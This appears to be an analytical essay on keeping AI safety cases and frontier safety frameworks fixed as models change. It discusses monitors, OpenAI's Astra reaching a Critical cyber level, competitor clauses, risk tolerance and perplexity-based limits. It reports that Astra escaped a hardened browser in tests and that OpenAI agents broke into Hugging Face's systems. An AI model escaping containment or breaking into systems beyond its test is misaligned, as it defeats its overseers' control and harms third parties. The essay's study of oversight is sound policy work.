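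Developers could describe limits on the setting instead of listing its contents, much as the mock drug application gave a range of blender speeds. A safety case could allow any tool that only reads information, and require an evaluation for tools that spend money or alter other people's systems. An engineer connecting a new calendar would check which kind of tool it was, without reviewing the whole safety case again.

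The limits also have to hold for combinations of tools. Reading confidential email and sending messages may each be harmless alone, but a model that can do both can leak the email.

OpenAI's legal framework gives some guidance on when to reassess a model. According to Blockport, it requires updates if the model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk. The second trigger is hard to apply to customers' integrations, because the developer may not know they exist. For a model on general sale, the developer would have to assume that customers will connect almost anything to it, and rely on safeguards the developer controls, such as filters and limits on each account. Internal uses are easier to define, which suggests starting there.

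### How quickly does a case go out of date?

Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had two versions 20 days apart, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both and recorded how its review differed between them. Outside review can also lag behind the models. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR's assessment of its misalignment section appeared 14 weeks later. Anthropic released Opus 5 after 15 July.

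Rapid revision is not necessarily a fault. METR's first draft review of the 2025 report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. But an engineer needs to know which version the reviewers accepted. For a model already in use, a developer could keep to that version until the reviewers approved the next, as Department of Energy contractors do.

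A numbered argument also makes the case easier to update. After a small change to the monitor, the company could repeat the monitoring tests and leave the claims about access unchanged. The scope of applicability that Anthropic used for Opus 4.1 similarly reduces the work for a modestly improved model. Neither helps much with a far more capable model, because new abilities can undermine several claims at once, so the developer needs a new case.

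### The policy behind the case

In the coding example, the 0.5% limit came from company policy. Suppose a manager wants the cheaper monitor, which brings the chance of an undetected attempt to 0.8%. If the manager persuaded the company to raise the limit to 1%, the monitor would pass, and every claim in the revised safety case could be true. The case would record how the model compared with the new limit, but not why the company had doubled the risk it was willing to accept.

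A policy also determines which models need a safety case. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework covers models it deploys externally, but covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A developer that narrowed its policy could stop writing cases for some models, which would leave no weakened case for anyone to object to.

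Westover raises another risk that lies outside any one model's case. Thieves could steal a company's research methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never deployed one itself. A case for the coding assistant would not normally cover this risk, so protection against it has to come from the company's wider policy.

Changes to the policy therefore need a separate comparison with the previous version, and someone other than the policy's author needs to accept them. This matters most while a developer is rewriting its standards, as OpenAI was with its Preparedness Framework in 2026. The list of policy changes in Anthropic's August report makes the comparison easier. Each safety case could also name the version of the policy it was written to satisfy. A reviewer could then see that the manager's cheaper monitor fails under the old version and passes under the new one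 because the company changed the limit to let it through.

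## Can the reference stay fixed while models and competitors change?

A reviewer who compares a revised safety policy with the old one assumes that the old one still fits the developer's models. In AI, that assumption can quickly become false. A rule written for a model that answers questions may be no use for a model that works alone for days and can break into computer networks. If the developer keeps the rule, it may control the wrong things, but if the rule is rewritten for each new model, outsiders can no longer tell whether the developer is accepting more risk than before.

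OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the company's policy "a living document". In 2026 a model reached the framework's highest level of danger before OpenAI had updated the text to deal with it.

### Astra and the missing Critical standard

In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had knowingly left the Critical safeguards unwritten and used an instruction to halt development as a stopgap.

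Two events in the summer of 2026 upset that plan. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Then, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of a different model, Astra, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

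On 18 August, Constantin reported that OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was milder. It called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and said it would "evolve" the text.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra had escaped from a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also added monitors that interrupt suspicious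 activity, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these might stop legitimate work too.

| What the framework said about Critical models | What OpenAI did | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The company expects to update the framework before any model reaches this level | It announced an update in August, after finding that Astra might have reached it | The update came too late for Astra |
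| Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work, and held back its largest run until 28 August | Unclear, because "further development" has no definition |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development | It isolated training from the internet more strictly and extended its monitoring | The safeguards grew stronger, but there was no written Critical standard to compare them with |
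| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release | It limited access, trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitors | OpenAI judged them sufficient |

The framework's instruction to halt can be read in two ways. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. If the new requirements counted as a Critical standard, OpenAI had specified one by then and was free to resume. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. The framework requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" that level, but its instruction to halt applies when a model reaches it, and OpenAI decides when that has happened.

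OpenAI may well have been more careful with Astra than its April 2025 framework required. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and it accepted delays to research. But an engineer could not have learned from the framework alone what Astra's safeguards had to achieve. OpenAI had apparently not replaced the framework by early December. Until it does, Astra's safeguards are the closest thing to a baseline for the next Critical model. OpenAI has published enough figures, such as the refusal rate, for outsiders to partly compare that model's safeguards with Astra's.

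### Static and marginal baselines

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to choose a starting point for measuring risk. With a static baseline, a developer picks a date, such as 2023, and always measures from the conditions of that date. With a marginal baseline, the developer measures only the risk its model adds beyond what people can already do, including with competitors' models.

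Suppose 10 of 100 novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with the tools of 2021. By 2026, 30 of 100 can do it with a rival's public model and 32 with a developer's new model. The new model helps 22 more novices per 100 than the 2021 tools did, but only 2 more than the rival's model. Both figures are correct, but a developer that used the second to screen its model might conclude that the model needed no special safeguards.

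A static baseline also becomes outdated. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use, novices without any AI will do better in 2026 than they did in 2021, so a comparison with 2021 will overstate how much the model helps. The Forum notes more generally that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some developers combine a fixed reference with a moving one. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with what tools available in 2021 offered, and its help to researchers with their productivity in 2024. But when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. The safeguards considered sufficient can therefore change with what competitors deploy, even though the capability threshold stays fixed.

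The version of Anthropic's policy that the Forum examined had a similar mixture. It compared a model without safeguards to a 2023 baseline, but allowed Anthropic to reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Meta counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models.

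### What the competitor clauses permit

OpenAI's clause on competitors has the most explicit conditions of those the Forum describes. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and the lack of comparable safeguards. It must also assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

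For change control, the public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions. Readers learn from it that OpenAI has departed from its earlier standard, and they get a date from which to compare. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's filter stops 99% of attacks and a rival's stops 60%, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 70% and still meet the requirement.

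The condition on overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but whether it does depends on the starting point. If the competitor's model already lets attackers do most of what they want, OpenAI could find that relaxing its own filter makes little difference to overall risk. The wording is also looser here, since OpenAI has to confirm the competitor's behaviour rigorously but only has to "assess" the effect of its own response.

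A rival's release could also lead the Safety Advisory Group to accept more risk without OpenAI formally changing its requirements, because the group considers other companies' models whenever it judges safeguards. The framework is unclear on whether the duty to tell the public would then apply.

Google's clause, as the Forum quotes it, has fewer conditions. Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Google may also adjust its security levels for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. A newly released model can easily meet this last condition, since people may have had only a few weeks to misuse it.

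### Two firms and a rising total

The Forum warns that a marginal baseline can produce "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. In an invented example, two firms each allow a new model to add no more than 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, measured against the other firm's latest model. Attackers use whichever model helps them most, so the riskiest model determines the total. Firm A starts with a model that creates a risk of 10 in 10,000.

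| Release | Risk per 10,000 a year | Rival's latest model | Added risk | Within the marginal limit of 2? | Within a static limit of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm B, first model | 12 | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm A, second model | 14 | 12 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm B, second model | 16 | 14 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Firm A, third model | 18 | 16 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Firm B, third model | 20 | 18 | 2 | Yes | No |

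The risk doubles over five releases, all of which pass, and would reach 30 after five more. Neither firm has broken its rule or edited its policy, so a reviewer comparing the old and new policies would find no change. Each new model is also riskier than the same firm's previous one by 4, twice the stated limit, because the increase from the rival's release in between counts as background.

The NRC's rule on radiation doses also lets small increases accumulate, since a reactor licensee can repeatedly use a tenth of the remaining gap between the dose and the legal limit. But the permitted steps shrink as the dose approaches that limit. The two firms have no such limit, and their steps stay the same size.

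If a third firm released a model with a risk of 40 and no safeguards, Firms A and B could each go straight to 42. The Forum's other worry about marginal baselines is that an irresponsible developer can shift the starting point for everyone in this way.

The example assumes that the risks overlap, as they do when an attacker needs only one model. Other risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, do not overlap, and in that case Firm A's third model adds its full 18 whatever Firm B has released. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a better reason to relax a filter against misuse than to relax the monitoring of one's own models, but OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between the two.

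### The cost to a careful firm

A static limit of 15 would have stopped the increase if both firms had kept to it. If only Firm A keeps to it, Firm B goes on to 20 and attackers use Firm B's model. Firm A loses customers and perhaps its influence over how the industry develops, and the public is no safer from misuse. The Forum therefore expects that a static standard could handicap a developer whose competitors are less strict, and that developers may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international standards.

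This is a strong argument about what Firm A should release, but it does not require Firm A to change how it measures risk. Firm A could report that its new model carries a risk of 18, that its limit is 15, and that it is exceeding the limit because Firm B already offers a model at 20. Readers would then see the exception and its size. If Firm A measured only from Firm B's model, the same release would appear as no increase in risk.

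The argument also weakens if firms follow each other. Firm B may have gone to 16 because it expected Firm A to do so. OpenAI's leaders have at times rejected this reasoning. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). But the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to do this under certain conditions.

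The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the field and share enough information for others to check. That would keep any single firm from becoming less strict than the others, but all of them could still lower their standards together.

### Risk tolerance as the fixed part

A developer could keep only its maximum acceptable risk fixed and revise the thresholds and safeguards under that limit as models change. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, developers scored poorly on stating such a limit. OpenAI's legal framework specifies a severity of harm but no maximum probability.

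A complete statement would need a severity, a probability, a period and a scope. It might read, "The chance that our models together cause an incident with more than 50 deaths will stay below 1 in 10,000 a year." The limit covers all the models together because, if it applied to each one separately, a developer with ten models could run ten times the risk.

Suppose a developer with that tolerance estimates a 10% chance that a capable group will try to use its model for an attack this year. The safeguards would miss 1% of such attempts, and 5% of the missed attempts would succeed. The risk is 1 in 20,000 (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05), half the limit. The next model is better at biology, so 25% of missed attempts would succeed. With the same safeguards, the risk would be 1 in 4,000, which is over the limit.

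To release the new model, the developer has to improve its safeguards until they miss no more than 0.4% of attempts. This may require different filters, different tests and a new capability threshold, but the comparison remains meaningful because the developer's tolerance is still 1 in 10,000. If the developer instead raised its tolerance to 3 in 10,000, anyone could see, without studying the filters, that it had accepted more risk.

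But the three inputs are guesses. In nuclear engineering, the Frontier Model Forum explains, estimates often rest on how frequently components have failed in the past. Frontier AI has little comparable history, so its estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from asking experts. Attackers, unlike mechanical components, also adapt to safeguards. If each of the three inputs were three times too low, the true risk of the first model would be about 1 in 740 instead of 1 in 20,000.

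Experience corrects such errors slowly. A developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but a real risk of 1 in 100, would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident (0.99¹⁰). A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence that it was meeting its limit.

The developer could also gain room under the tolerance by changing how it estimates risk. A more optimistic panel of experts might halve the estimate without any change to the model, much as new software could have lowered the water requirement in the backup pump example. Changing the method therefore changes what the tolerance allows. One remedy is to run any new method on both the last accepted model and the new one. If the new method cut the old model's estimated risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, readers would know how much of any later improvement came from the change in method.

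These problems make a numerical tolerance a poor automatic test for releases. It may still be useful as a reference for judging changes, because a relative claim is easier to support than an absolute one. Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 may agree that a filter that misses twice as many attacks roughly doubles that risk.

Someone also has to choose the numerical limit. The Forum says that decisions about acceptable risk need public debate and cannot be left to developers alone. Governments have already done part of the work of defining severity. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, treats an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A developer that adopted an official definition would at least not be setting the severity half of its own limit.

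### Shared limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a more measurable reference in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats progress in prediction as the main source of new abilities. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8.

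Developers would promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Stanciuc notes, however, that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be.

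A common limit would directly address the two-firm problem, because both firms would measure from the same fixed number and neither would fall behind the other by respecting it. The number would also be harder to change quietly than one company's definition of "severe".

The reference would first need a common unit. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total score of 120. If the first splits the passage into 120 tokens and the second into 160, they score 1.0 and 0.75 per token. A limit that stops models scoring below 0.8 would then stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, provided that everyone tested on the same text.

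A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December in response to the proposal. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure, which does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A developer could therefore stay at the limit and keep producing more capable models.

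In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained 10 points a year on a capability index, models held at a perplexity limit would still gain about 5. After two years, a model at the limit would be about one year of frontier progress more capable than the model people had in mind when they set it. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, where a cap might also lead developers to put more effort into the later stages of training.

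So a perplexity limit could stay fixed while the models that met it became more dangerous. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to detect this, and developers would have to revise them as training methods changed. Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one had a strong monitor and the other had none.

A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody independent has to accept the evidence before a limit moves, as the NRC does when it grants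 a licence amendment. But the proposal left open both the first threshold and the evidence needed to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Downes would be right if developers decided both themselves as they approached the threshold.

### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA takes a different approach to medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers want to retrain the software as they collect more data, and under the ordinary rules many of those updates would need a new submission. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the agency could accept a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices two years later.

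A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and how it will deliver updates. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

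Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The accepted version finds 90% of strokes and correctly clears 85% of healthy patients. The plan allows the company to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, provided that each new version matches or beats both figures on a fixed set of 2,000 scans. A version that scores 93% and 86% can go to hospitals, but one that scores 94% and 83% cannot, even though it finds more strokes, because it would raise too many false alarms. The plan does not cover extending the software to look for tumours, so the company would have to go back to the FDA for that change.

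The software can change many times while the limits and tests stay the same. Every version has to meet the original limits, so performance cannot keep slipping by a percentage point with each update, as it could if the company compared each version only with the last. The law also guards against drift between products. A manufacturer that uses such a device as the predicate for a new one must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. The company generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself.

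OpenAI's framework contains a rough equivalent of a device plan. It sorts changes into those that need review and those that do not, but gives no figures or tests for doing so. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, means that the earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards are "no longer reasonably applicable". If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

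A developer could write a fuller plan for routine changes to a model already in use. It might allow a new filter that stops at least as many attacks from a fixed set as the old one did, further training that doesn't worsen results on named safety tests, and new tools that only read information. Some of the fixed tests would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained against them could pass without making the model safer. The tests would also need replacing as attackers found new methods, and the plan could require the developer to run the old and new tests side by side before retiring any.

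The approach works for the stroke software because the company knows what the software is for and roughly how it will improve. A frontier developer does not know what its next generation of models will be able to do. No reasonable plan for GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered Astra, which reached a capability level that OpenAI had never had to protect before. A plan could still have specified which work must stop when a model goes beyond what the plan covers, and who must agree before that work resumes.
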